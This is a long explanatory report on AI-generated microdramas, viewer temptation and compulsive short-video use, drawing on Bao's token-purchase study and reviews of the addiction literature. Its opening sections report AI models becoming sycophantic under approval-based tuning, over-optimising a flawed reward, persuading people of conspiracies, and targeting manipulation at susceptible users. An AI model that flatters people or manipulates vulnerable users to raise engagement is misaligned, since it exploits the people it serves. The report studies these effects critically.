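The checks before release had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update within days. It first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

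OpenAI's update reached real users, unlike the models in the laboratory studies, but it combined several changes, so their separate effects are hard to identify. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings likely made the shift worse because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The main lesson for a story platform comes from the A/B test, which measured approval. The results were good, and OpenAI released the model but soon had to withdraw it.

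People can also approve of a model that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories. Participants rated the models that argued for the theories as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. A later correction reversed the change in belief, but training on ratings collected before it would have favored the models that promoted conspiracy theories.

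Meta's character chatbots failed in a different way. In the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but the depth of real engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard against a flawed predictor, and now aim to keep that figure below 65%. The team was also counting emojis, so it noticed that this version used far more of them. Its main response measures include length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not guilt, withheld information or pressure to stay, so the published results can't show whether these rose along with engagement.

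### What carries over to serial fiction

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on audience response to serial fiction and then checked it for manipulation. The closest work, *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), trains a model to plan the next chapter of a book and rewards each plan according to how much it helps another model predict the chapter the author wrote. A plan that resolves a conflict can score well if the author resolved it in that chapter, but the same plan might score badly if the reward were continued viewing.

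The selection process should carry over to serial stories, because it depends only on some endings raising the score more than others, but it will select for different things. Counting fabrications makes sense for a prosecutor's claims but means little for a story, which is invented anyway. The nearest equivalents are tricks played on viewers, such as a cut that promises an answer and doesn't give one, a notification that misdescribes the next episode, or a secret that the plot keeps postponing past the point where viewers have to pay. These tricks would be harder to spot than a false claim about a ticket, because a model that learned them would still be writing plausible melodrama.

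Viewers also give the model much less information than chatbot users do. A chatbot answers one person, who may have just described being lonely or tempted to use drugs, and it can adjust every sentence to that person. A microdrama episode is normally the same for everybody, which gives susceptible viewers some accidental protection. Suppose a manipulative ending raises continuation from 50% to 90% among the most susceptible 2% of viewers, and lowers it by one percentage point among the rest, who find it tacky. The overall rate falls by 0.18 points (0.8 gained and 0.98 lost), so the ending loses its A/B test.

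If the platform can make two versions and tell from viewing histories who should get which, the loss disappears. The 2% get the manipulative ending, everyone else gets the ordinary one, and the overall rate rises by 0.8 points. Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting in their chatbot. For it to happen within a single serial, the episodes, or at least the endings, would have to be personalized. A recommendation system could have nearly the same effect without personalized episodes by sending the most manipulative series to the people who respond to it.

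## Do viewers of paid microdramas watch more than they intended?

Viewing logs don't show how long people intended to watch, but token purchases give some indication. Someone who buys enough tokens for seven episodes probably plans to watch about seven more. *Just One More Clip* (Renjie Bao, 2025) uses these purchases to study one hit series on a microdrama app in the United States. By this estimate, paying viewers planned to watch about 28 one-minute episodes but watched 51, or 82% more. This is the most direct evidence available on unplanned viewing of microdramas, but the series, released in early 2024, was made by humans and not tuned with AI.

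### One series, four token packages

The series has 80 episodes. The first nine are free, and viewers unlock the rest one at a time with tokens. It cost $70,000 to make. The platform spent more than $600,000 advertising it in a month and took in $3.5 million in the first month. The series accounted for 59% of all viewing on the app, so it was not a typical title.

Bao had complete activity logs for a random tenth of the app's users and kept 11,512 of the 66,953 people in the original sample. The largest cuts removed people who watched episodes out of order and people who started too late for the data to show whether they finished. Bao also dropped anyone who had unlocked another series before or during this one, or who had unlocked episodes with a subscription or by watching ads. Of those who remained, more than three-quarters paid nothing, and 1,340 (12%) watched to the end.

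When viewers ran out of tokens, the app offered them four packages:

| Price | Episodes covered, on average | Price per episode | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | 7.5 | $0.67 | 34% |
| $9.99 | 16.6 | $0.60 | 36% |
| $19.99 | 36.7 | $0.54 | 20% |
| $29.99 | 81.5 | $0.37 | 11% |

Finishing the series takes 71 paid episodes. The largest package covers them all for $29.99, while ten of the smallest cost $49.90. A viewer who expects to finish should therefore buy the largest, so Bao treats buying a smaller one as a sign that the viewer expects to stop sooner. One viewer in the data bought the smallest package repeatedly and finished the series in a single night.

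Bao treated each buyer's first package as the amount they planned to watch, and compared it with what they went on to watch. Bao also compared what buyers spent with the lowest price for the same number of episodes. About 39% overspent, and the average overspend across all buyers was $5.51. When a $4.99 package bought between episodes 10 and 70 ran out, 31% of its buyers stopped watching and the rest bought more tokens.

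The 82% figure may be too high. The average package sold covers about 25 episodes, and people tended to buy the largest one at the start, so the 28 planned episodes seem to include only paid ones. The 51 watched episodes appear to include the nine free ones. If so, buyers planned to watch 28 paid episodes and watched 42, which is still 50% more.

### Is buying a small package a mistake?

Buying a small package may simply be a sensible way to try a series. Suppose a viewer at the paywall might want to finish the series, but otherwise expects to lose interest within a few episodes. Buying the large package at once costs $29.99 either way. Buying the small one first costs $4.99 if the viewer loses interest and $34.98 if the viewer then buys the large one. Starting with the small package costs less on average unless the viewer is at least 83% sure of finishing.

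That explains only a single small purchase, but repeated small purchases can also make sense if the viewer might lose interest at any point. If a buyer has a 31% chance of quitting each time a small package runs out, buying small every time costs about $16 on average, roughly half the price of the large package. Some of these buyers will reach episode 80 and find they overspent, but their purchases were still reasonable when they made them. Bao's method also assigns a plan to people who had none. It counts someone who buys the smallest package to see how it goes as having planned to watch about seven episodes.

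Bao replies that viewers learn quickly whether they like the series. About 92% of them continued after the first episode, 97% after the second and around 99% after each of the next few. Even among people who bought tokens after episode 40, who should have known their own taste by then, a third spent more than they needed to, and the average overspend was $2.79. These are fair points, but a viewer who knows by episode 3 that a story is fun may still not know whether it will be fun at episode 60.

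Bao also doubts that people bought small packages to keep to a budget, because more than half of users did all their viewing in one session. But that figure covers everyone in the sample, and most of them watched only free episodes, so it is weak evidence of how buyers spread out their spending.

A stricter check accounts for viewers who buy a small package to sample a series. Bao took everyone who bought a $4.99 package within a given stretch of episodes, replaced the first such purchase with a larger package, and recalculated the cost of what they actually watched. Viewers who kept going would usually have saved money, while those who stopped would have wasted about $5. The average saving includes both groups, so sensible samplers lower it, and Bao calls it a lower bound on overspending.

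| Episodes | Buyers of the $4.99 package | Average saving if they had bought the $9.99 one |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 797 | −$1.72 |
| 20–30 | 203 | −$0.72 |
| 30–40 | 140 | −$0.84 |
| 40–50 | 97 | $0.20 |
| 50–60 | 74 | $0.30 |
| 60–70 | 83 | $2.62 |
| 70–80 | 154 | −$3.28 |

Up to episode 40, the smallest package was on average the better buy. Savings appear only between episodes 40 and 70, which have 254 of the 1,548 observations. Two of the three savings are 30 cents or less, and Bao reports no margin of error for any of them. Switching to the $19.99 package would have saved money only between episodes 40 and 50, and switching to the $29.99 package would never have saved money.

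The $2.62 entry is the most convincing, because a viewer with fewer than 20 episodes left has little reason to be unsure about finishing. The negative entries mean that most small purchases are consistent with sensible sampling, but they don't show that early buyers were in control, since a lower bound can be far below the true value. The check supports the claim that some viewers kept underestimating how much more they would watch, but not that the whole gap between 28 and 51 was a failure of self-control.

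### A temptation that moves with the viewer

For viewers who do underestimate, Bao offers an explanation based on three quantities:

- *x* is the true value of a minute of the series, compared with whatever else the viewer would be doing. It can be negative.
- *κ* (kappa) is temptation, an extra pull per minute that feels like value but isn't.
- *χ* (chi) is how many minutes ahead the temptation reaches.

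A viewer about to start episode *t* judges a one-minute episode *τ* like this:

perceived value = *x* + *κ* if *τ* < *t* + *χ*, and *x* otherwise

Suppose *χ* is 2, so the temptation covers the episode about to start and the one after it. Bao's September 2025 estimate of *κ* is 18.5 cents a minute. If the series is worth 12 cents a minute less to a viewer than going to bed, a tempting episode feels worth 6.5 cents a minute more.

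| Episode being judged | Before episode 1 | Before episode 2 | Before episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.5¢ | | |
| 2 | +6.5¢ | +6.5¢ | |
| 3 | −12¢ | +6.5¢ | +6.5¢ |
| 4 | −12¢ | −12¢ | +6.5¢ |
| 5 | −12¢ | −12¢ | −12¢ |

Before episode 1, the viewer plans to watch two episodes and go to bed. After episode 1, episode 3 has become tempting too, so the viewer again plans to watch two more. This repeats before every episode, so the viewer always means to stop in two minutes but watches all 80 episodes. By their own standards, they end up $9.60 worse off, even if every episode is free.

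Only people for whom *x* lies between −*κ* and zero watch more than they intended. Someone who enjoys the series would have chosen to watch it all anyway, and someone who dislikes it by more than 18.5 cents a minute never starts. The viewer must also be naive, meaning unaware that the temptation will move, because a viewer who foresaw all 80 episodes would go to bed at once.

Longer episodes weaken the trap because they force a bigger decision. If each episode lasts *n* minutes, its perceived value is

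*n* · *x* + min(*n*, *χ*) · *κ*

With four-minute episodes, our viewer would lose 4 × 12 = 48 cents of true value but feel only 2 × 18.5 = 37 cents of temptation, because the temptation lasts only two minutes. The episode feels worth −11 cents, so the viewer doesn't start it. A viewer who loses only 5 cents a minute would still start it, because −20 + 37 is positive. The longer the episodes, the closer viewers must be to enjoying the series for temptation to make them watch.

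This is a precise version of Chan's remark about watching for half an hour one minute at a time. It depends on the assumption that people decide once per episode whether to watch, then watch to the end. But viewers can close the app halfway through a four-minute episode, or keep watching without deciding anything if the next episode starts automatically.

In slides from May, Bao (2026) also compares 353 dramas. Each extra minute of episode length is associated with a series completion rate about 2.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 11.4%. This fits the model, but total running time could also explain it. The comparison holds the number of episodes constant, so a drama with longer episodes takes longer to finish, and more people will drop out for that reason alone.

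### What the model estimates

To apply the model to the app, Bao added prices, chance events and habit. Habit here means that each episode watched in a sitting makes the next ones more enjoyable. Package sales help show how far ahead viewers' temptation reaches. People whose temptation reaches five minutes ahead expect to watch little and buy the smallest package, while those whose temptation reaches half an hour ahead buy a larger one. In the September 2025 paper, the estimated average is 6.6 minutes. Temptation reaches more than eight minutes ahead for a quarter of viewers, and more than an hour ahead for about 1%.

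The model also estimates user surplus, which is the value people got from watching, not counting temptation, minus what they paid and the value of what else they could have done with the time. In the September 2025 version, the average surplus was 21 cents per user, although about half of users had a negative surplus. Without temptation, the average would have been 74 cents. People who liked the series moderately lost the most, because they kept paying for something they only half wanted.

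These estimates have changed with each version. In the April 2025 draft, Bao put the average duration of temptation at 4.7 minutes and the surplus at $0.33. The May 2026 slides report a surplus of −$0.25, which means watching leaves the average user worse off. The newest version's abstract, reproduced in *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a duration of 11.2 minutes. The 82% figure has stayed the same because it is a count from the data and doesn't depend on the model.

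The main announced change in the 2026 model is that viewers learn how much they like the series, whereas the earlier model assumed they knew from the start. They begin with a guess and correct it after each episode, by less each time as they gain experience. The estimated temptation lasts longer in the new model, even though learning is the main rival explanation for small purchases and might be expected to leave less for temptation to explain. Other details also changed, including the average package sizes, so the published results don't show how much of the shift comes from learning.

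The average surplus is small in every version compared with spending of more than $5 per user. Whether it is positive or negative depends on how Bao sets up the model, and even more on how one regards habit. In the September 2025 estimates, the average user got $4.30 of enjoyment from habit and $1.43 from the series itself. Bao counts both as real benefits. A critic who saw the growing wish to continue as part of the problem would subtract the $4.30, leaving the average user about $4 worse off with the same viewing behavior.

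### Simulating larger packages, limits and breaks

Bao used the 2026 model to simulate what would happen if the platform changed its rules. No platform has tested the changes on viewers as part of this research.

| Change | User surplus | Platform profit per user | Users who buy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 | 23% |
| Remove the $4.99 package | $0.21 | $4.01 | 14% |
| Remove the $4.99 and $9.99 packages | $0.32 | $3.64 | 12% |
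| Default limit, opting out costs the equivalent of 10¢ | −$0.16 | $4.54 | 20% |
| Default limit, opting out costs the equivalent of 50¢ | $0.06 | $3.87 | 18% |
| One-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.20 | $5.09 | 22% |
| Five-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.07 | $4.61 | 20% |

Larger packages work like longer episodes. A viewer tempted for the next five minutes might pay $4.99 for seven episodes but not $9.99 for sixteen. But larger packages also prevent people from sampling the series cheaply, and the earlier check suggests that many people want to.

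The default limit lets people watch only the free episodes and those covered by their first package, unless they opt out before they start. Opting out could involve a fee or just some hassle. The limit relies on naivety, because people who wrongly expect to stop after one package see no reason to opt out. If the fee or hassle is equivalent to 10 cents, 77% of users accept the limit. At 50 cents, 99% do, which makes it close to a cap for everyone, though keen viewers can still buy the $29.99 package and finish.

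A break works by outlasting the temptation to keep watching. If viewers are tempted only by episodes that start within three minutes, a five-minute advertisement puts the next one too far off to tempt them. Bao assumes that the temptation fades during the wait. The Bejeweled experiment, in which most players refused to wait even a minute, gives some reason to doubt this. A break that falls on a cliffhanger might leave viewers just as eager to continue, or more so.

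Every change in the table costs the platform more than it gives viewers. Without the $4.99 package, for example, the average user gains 46 cents and the platform loses $1.31 per user. An extra view costs the platform almost nothing, so its profit in the model nearly equals what users spend. The average user therefore spends about $1.31 less and gives up viewing worth about 85 cents to them. A company has no financial reason to make such a change unless it brings people back more often or protects the company's reputation, and the model includes neither effect.

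Bao also extends the estimates to TikTok and calculates a loss to American users of $10.2 billion a month. Bao's slides present this as a "fun exercise", and it deserves little weight because it assumes that people scrolling through free, unconnected clips have the same tastes and temptations as the audience of one melodrama. Experiments are a better guide for social media. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) use a field experiment to estimate that digital addiction accounts for about a third of social media use.

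### Cliffhanger, paywall or habit?

None of these results isolates the effect of cliffhangers. In a paid microdrama, the request for money comes with the cliffhanger, and *Micro-Drama as Soft Power* describes cliffhangers as "purchase prompts". Everyone in Bao's sample saw the same endings, so the data cannot show how many would have stopped if episode 17 had ended without a cliffhanger.

The model makes the separation even harder because it gives every episode the same basic value to a given viewer. Suppose someone at episode 10 plans to watch seven more, and episode 17 ends with the heiress locked in a cellar. The viewer now has a reason to continue that they didn't have when they made the plan. Some people would call this temptation, and others would say that the story has become more interesting. Bao's estimates would divide the cliffhanger's effect between temptation and habit, and Bao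 says the data cannot distinguish present bias (giving too much weight to immediate pleasure) from inertia. An app could separate the effects by randomly assigning viewers to tense or calm endings while keeping the paywall in the same place.

In the model, if AI tuning raised *κ* from 18.5 to 25 cents a minute through better endings, the trap would also catch people for whom the series is worth 20 cents a minute less than going to bed. They would not have started watching with the weaker endings. But tuning could equally raise *x* by making the story better, and viewing time would go up in both cases.

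Bao's data also contain little evidence about long-term habits. Only 3.6% of people who unlocked this series unlocked another, and the app's 30-day return rate was 2.7%. For most buyers, any problem was limited to a late night and a few wasted dollars. Compulsive use means repeated loss of control that harms other parts of life, and researchers study it mainly with surveys.

### A bill of 200,000 yuan

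Some people spend far more. The highest total in Bao's sample is $69.96, but Bao excluded anyone who was already watching other series, which probably ruled out the app's heaviest customers. A Phoenix TV talk show, written up in 凤凰网's *AI短剧热潮* (2026), discussed a viewer nearly 70 years old who made almost 5,000 payments for microdramas over two years, totaling more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). That is around seven payments a day, averaging about 40 yuan ($6) each, which is close to the price of the smallest package on Bao's menu.

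It is unclear from the account which series the viewer was watching, whether AI had made them, or whether the viewer regretted the spending. As one extreme case, it can't show how many older people spend like this. It does show that payments that are each too small to prompt much thought can add up to a large bill. A member of the studio audience said that the last few seconds of an episode are held back for the next one, and people pay before they have had time to think.

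The guests disagreed about whether platforms should step in. The film producer Tan Fei wanted a separate version for people over 60 that would encourage them to watch less. Wang Kaiyan, who founded a company that makes AI microdramas and so has an interest in the answer, said that older people pay willingly because the stories make them happy. The commentator Shi Shusi felt in no position to lecture older viewers, since their families are not there to keep them company. For a lonely viewer, the alternative to another episode may be worth very little. In Bao's terms, that raises *x*, so the same hours of viewing would involve less temptation and more real benefit. Payment records alone cannot show whether temptation or benefit kept such a viewer buying.

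## What does the evidence on compulsive short-video use show?

Psychologists who study compulsive use mostly ask people about it directly. Their evidence comes from short-video apps, such as TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and from social media more widely. None of it comes from AI-made serials, and very little concerns microdramas. People who say they can't control their short-video use also tend to report more stress, anxiety and trouble paying attention. It is much less certain that the videos cause those problems.

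### How researchers measure loss of control

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, a widely used questionnaire, has six questions, one for each supposed component of addiction:

- salience: social media dominates the person's thoughts
- mood modification: the person uses it to feel better
- tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect
- withdrawal: the person feels bad without it
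- conflict: it harms work, study or relationships
- relapse: attempts to cut down fail

The relapse question asks how often in the past year people have "tried to cut down on the use of social media without success". Each of the six questions is answered from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals range from 6 to 30. *From Emotional (Dys)Regulation to Internet Addiction*, a study of young Italian adults, gives 24 as the best cut-off for a possible clinical diagnosis, which requires an average answer of "often". *Prevalence and associated factors of ADHD symptoms among higher education students*, a 2026 study from southern Ethiopia, used the same scale but split students into "high" and "low" addiction at their own average score of 17, which is an average answer slightly below "sometimes". Splitting at the average puts roughly half of almost any group in the "high" category, even if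 its members rarely use social media.

Scales for short video have similar problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Problematic TikTok Use Severity, Self-Control, and School Engagement*, asked Chinese students to rate statements such as "I can spend hours exclusively watching various short-form videos on TikTok". Someone who likes to spend a free Sunday that way could agree without having lost control of their TikTok use. The three earlier studies cited in the paper put the share of problematic TikTok users at 7.7%, 8.7% and 34.2%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between countries, but Liu and colleagues also blame lenient criteria.

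Researchers on short video rarely use phone logs, which can record viewing to the second. In *Taming the endless scroll?*, Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or younger. They found 15 different questionnaires for problematic use and no studies that used logged viewing. Definitions of "excessive" viewing ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. The average user of a Chinese microdrama app watches 26.9 hours a month, or about 52 minutes a day, which is below all of these thresholds. That figure leaves out whatever else the person watches.

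Even with viewing logs, a researcher couldn't tell whether someone who watched for three hours had planned an evening off or had been trying to get to sleep.

### What the large reviews found

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the most publicized review, appeared in *Psychological Bulletin* and covered 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier engagement with short video was associated with poorer cognition (*r* = −0.34) and poorer mental health (*r* = −0.21). Within cognition, the strongest correlations were with attention (−0.38) and the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). Short-video use did not correlate with self-esteem or body image.

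*r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Among 100 people in the upper half for short-video use, about 50 would be in the worse half for mental health if the two were unrelated. If both scores follow a bell curve, that number rises to about 57 with a correlation of −0.21 and about 61 with −0.34. Differences of that size matter across a population, but they are little help in predicting any one person's mental health.

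"Use" in these studies can mean hours watched or a score on an addiction scale. Brown (2025), in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, a critical piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, sets out how much this changes the review's results:

| How the studies measured use | Correlation with cognition | Correlation with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 | −0.10 (not significant) |
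| Emotional attachment to the app | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Addiction scale | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The cognition results come from only 14 studies, all from China and nearly all on problematic use. Brown argues that if watching damaged people's minds, those who watched longer should be clearly worse off, but their mental health is barely worse. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people report their hours inaccurately, and random errors weaken a correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong.

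In *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies with 96,676 participants and separated problematic use from routine use, meaning hours or frequency. Positive correlations here mean more symptoms. Problematic use had a correlation of 0.34 with depression, 0.38 with anxiety and 0.44 with stress. Routine use had a correlation of 0.09 with depression, which lost its statistical significance when the researchers removed any one of several studies. Its correlation with anxiety was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. In their discussion section, the researchers nevertheless call this a significant negative association and suggest that ordinary viewing may relieve anxiety, but the result supports neither claim.

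The two reviews shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because they draw on the same young literature and must share many studies. Of the 58 studies in the second review, 55 were from China and 52 were cross-sectional, meaning they questioned people only once. Tang and colleagues used only the first round of answers even from the few studies that followed people over time. Most of the studies in the *Psychological Bulletin* review were cross-sectional too. Nguyen and colleagues note that only 48% of the studies they reviewed controlled for confounding variables, most often age and gender, and that about 10% controlled for other social media use. A correlation attributed to short video may therefore partly reflect the use of Instagram or of phones in general.

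Some of the correlation between anxiety and scores on addiction scales probably comes from the questions themselves. These scales commonly ask whether people use an app to escape worry or feel uneasy without it. Anxious people are likely to say yes because they are anxious, which raises their scores for compulsive use even if they report their feelings accurately.

Ebster and colleagues reviewed studies of young people and rated the strength of the evidence "low" for 12 of them and "very low" for 30. They also describe an Austrian study of 29 students in which the heavy users' brains responded more weakly to a rare signal, which may mean they were paying less attention. The study included only 14 heavy users and measured them once, so it can't show whether short videos changed their brains.

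### Which comes first?

Anxious or easily distracted people may turn to short video for relief. Dolan (2025) reports in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* that Nguyen and colleagues accept this possibility. Questioning the same people more than once helps test this, because a cause has to come before its effect.

A 2026 study, *Relationships Between Psychological Resilience, Rejection Sensitivity, and Short-Video Addiction in University Students*, shows how much a correlation can shrink once a model accounts for where each student started. At the first survey, students who were more sensitive to rejection also scored higher on short-video addiction, with a correlation of 0.44. After the adjustment, addiction scores barely predicted rejection sensitivity six months later (0.01), while rejection sensitivity predicted slightly higher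 addiction (0.11). Addiction did not predict later resilience either, but less resilient students later scored a little higher on addiction. The results cover only these two traits over six months, so they don't show whether compulsive viewing affects sleep or schoolwork, where an effect might appear faster.

Liu and colleagues report a more worrying effect, that problematic TikTok use reduces self-control. They surveyed 590 students three times over a year. Those with more problematic TikTok use at the start had less self-control six months later, and students with less self-control were less engaged with their studies six months after that. This pattern appeared only in men, and it was stronger for students who mainly watched than for those who posted. The researchers controlled for age, time on TikTok and earlier engagement with study, but they do not list earlier self-control as a control.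 If the students with little self-control in the second survey already had little in the first, TikTok may not have reduced it.

In one study, viewers seem to have benefited. *Digital gratification* used a long-running Chinese household survey to compare changes in depression scores between rural residents who took up frequent short-video viewing and those who did not. The new viewers' mental health improved at first, but the benefit faded. The improvement was larger in poorer regions, where people may have had fewer other things to do. People chose whether to watch, so something else in their lives could explain both the viewing and the better mood.

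Experiments on short video itself are rare. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lin and others in which heavier viewers had poorer sustained attention in a one-off survey, but a longer experiment found no significant change after people used short video. One null result can't rule out harm, especially harm that takes years to appear, but it is a reason not to read the −0.38 for attention as the size of an effect.

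### Paying people to put the phone down

The strongest causal evidence comes from social media. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to log their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Economists usually define addiction by two features, and the researchers tested for each with a randomly assigned treatment.

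One experiment tested for habit formation, meaning that use today raises the desire to use tomorrow, by paying some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some people set daily time limits that were hard to override. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone who fully controlled their own use would have no reason to do.

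Those 22 minutes are the direct effect. Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate that without self-control problems people would use these apps 48 minutes, or 31%, less a day. The extra minutes come from habit. In the payment results, a cut of one minute in one three-week period led to a cut of about 0.34 minutes in the next (19 ÷ 56) and 0.21 in the one after (12 ÷ 56). As a rough calculation, if the effect keeps fading at the same rate, a lasting cut of one minute eventually grows to about 1.9 minutes, and 22 minutes grows to about 42. The full model makes further assumptions and gives 48.

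The 22-minute figure is better supported than the 48-minute one. If habits compound as the model implies, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. The researchers think people may have lost some motivation, though habits may also matter less than the model implies. On the other hand, the model assumes that the limits removed every self-control problem, and if they removed only some, the true figure is higher. The participants were volunteers in a pandemic year, and the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

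People also foresaw most of their own use. The control group underestimated its use over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. In Bao's microdrama data, by contrast, buyers watched far more than their first token package covered. Someone who accurately predicts wasting two hours a day on an app still has a self-control problem, so measuring unplanned viewing can miss overuse that people have come to expect of themselves. Predicting three weeks of familiar app use, with a reminder of recent use, is also much easier than guessing at a paywall how long you will keep watching a new story.

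The effect of self-control problems varies widely from person to person. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues report that these problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change their phone use.

People paid to cut back benefited modestly. They scored lower on an addiction scale, and their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of that gain came from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, four weeks without Facebook also improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A 2025 trial found an improvement of about 0.05 from five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram. These results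 make it hard to believe that social media is ruining the typical adult's mental health, though a few weeks may be too short to undo a long habit, and an average could hide large benefits for the people who are struggling most.

### Is it an addiction?

Psychiatrists have no agreed diagnosis for compulsive use of short video or social media. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder, but neither recognises a disorder of social media use. Economists can use "addiction" to mean a mixture of habit and weak self-control, without implying an illness, but headlines blur this sense with the psychiatric one.

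Critics say that the questionnaires count ordinary enthusiasm as a symptom. Liam Satchell and colleagues made the point with a partly joking experiment, described in the British magazine The Psychologist. They took items from social media addiction scales and replaced the apps with friends, so that people reported whether they had "spent more time with friends than I initially intended". Under the usual scoring procedure, which counts a person as addicted if they meet enough of the criteria, 558 of 807 people (69%) were addicted to their friends, according to an article from the University of Derby. A scale that gives this result measures how much people like something as well as how much trouble it causes them.

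People may also overestimate their own addiction. Nature Asia's *Psychology: Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarizes research by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who surveyed 380 American Instagram users. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage encourages this overestimate. They found 4,383 American articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". In a second study of 824 users, participants prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. The label itself may therefore do some harm, at least to how people feel immediately afterwards.

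The 2% figure is uncertain, though, because it represents about eight people and also comes from a questionnaire. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, 41% reported at least one of the more severe signs of phone addiction "often" or "always". The total will be very different if several signs are required instead of one, and no diagnosis exists that sets the number. Anderson and Wood's participants were also 44 years old on average, as a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) points out. Teenagers might answer differently.

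Esther Rincón, another psychologist quoted there, gives the main reply to the critics, which is that clinicians see serious cases, including children failing at school and families in conflict, whether or not a diagnostic manual names the condition. Patients rarely say they are addicted to Instagram. They usually come in for something else, such as anxiety, depression or a drug problem, and the compulsive use turns up alongside it. Clinics see the worst cases, so this testimony can't show how common the problem is, but it is enough to answer anyone who argues that compulsive use is harmless because it isn't a recognized diagnosis.

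Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. If 2% of the roughly 600 million people who watch microdramas in China each month were at risk, that would be 12 million people. The 2% figure is for Instagram and may not apply to microdrama viewers at all, so this only illustrates the possible scale.

### From the feed to the serial

There is little evidence on microdrama viewers themselves. QuestMobile's totals don't measure intentions, and Bao's purchase records probably miss the heaviest customers. The large reviews add little. Tang and colleagues did not restrict content, so a study of microdramas would have qualified, but only 16 of their 58 studies named a platform, mainly TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels.

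The existing scales would also be poor measures of compulsive serial watching. Someone who finishes a 60-episode series in an evening has spent the evening watching short videos and may have thought about little else, which would raise their score on several items. Yet nobody would call a person compulsive for watching a film of the same length. The questions about failed attempts to stop and harm to the rest of life would work much better for serials than those about hours and preoccupation.

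Some of what researchers have learned about feeds should apply directly to microdrama apps. Both offer very short items on a phone that is always within reach, and both can start the next one automatically. Ebster and colleagues single out infinite scroll because it removes natural stopping points. Continuous play between episodes does much the same. The wide spread in Allcott and colleagues' results probably carries over too. A change that raises average viewing time by five minutes could have no effect on most people and add an hour for a few.

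A serial should be harder to leave partway through than a feed. Someone scrolling through unrelated clips loses nothing in particular by closing the app, while a viewer who leaves a serial at episode 30 misses the answer to a question built up over half an hour. But a serial ends, which a feed never does. After episode 60, the viewer knows who the heiress is and has a good reason to stop. In Bao's data, very few of the people who had unlocked the hit series unlocked another.

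That protection depends on the story ending. Each extra episode of a human-made series costs money, and a story that has been shot has a fixed length. A studio that generates episodes with AI can add 20 more for very little money when the continuation rate is still high at episode 55, or have a sequel ready to play as soon as the last scene ends. A viewer of such a series would have the unanswered question that a feed lacks, but not the stopping point that a serial normally provides. No study in these reviews has examined such viewers.

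## When does holding attention become manipulation?

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, though philosophers disagree about what that involves. It is different from compulsive use, which describes the viewer's behavior. People can watch compulsively without anyone having manipulated them, and a company can manipulate someone into watching a single extra episode. Philosophers have mostly discussed guilt trips, advertising, ride-hailing apps and video recommendations rather than serial fiction, so the verdicts on serials below come from applying their definitions.

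Four invented cases help to show where the definitions differ:

- An ordinary cliffhanger: episode 12 ends with the heiress's DNA result half out of its envelope, and episode 13 reveals it. Everyone sees the same cut.
- A token paywall: the free episodes end at the peak of suspense, and the app gives the price of the next one only as "67 tokens".
- A personal ending: a model predicts that one viewer is about to leave, so the app shows that viewer a different ending.
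- A plot for a lonely viewer: software infers from someone's viewing that they are lonely, and the app generates a story that plays on it.

### Hidden influence

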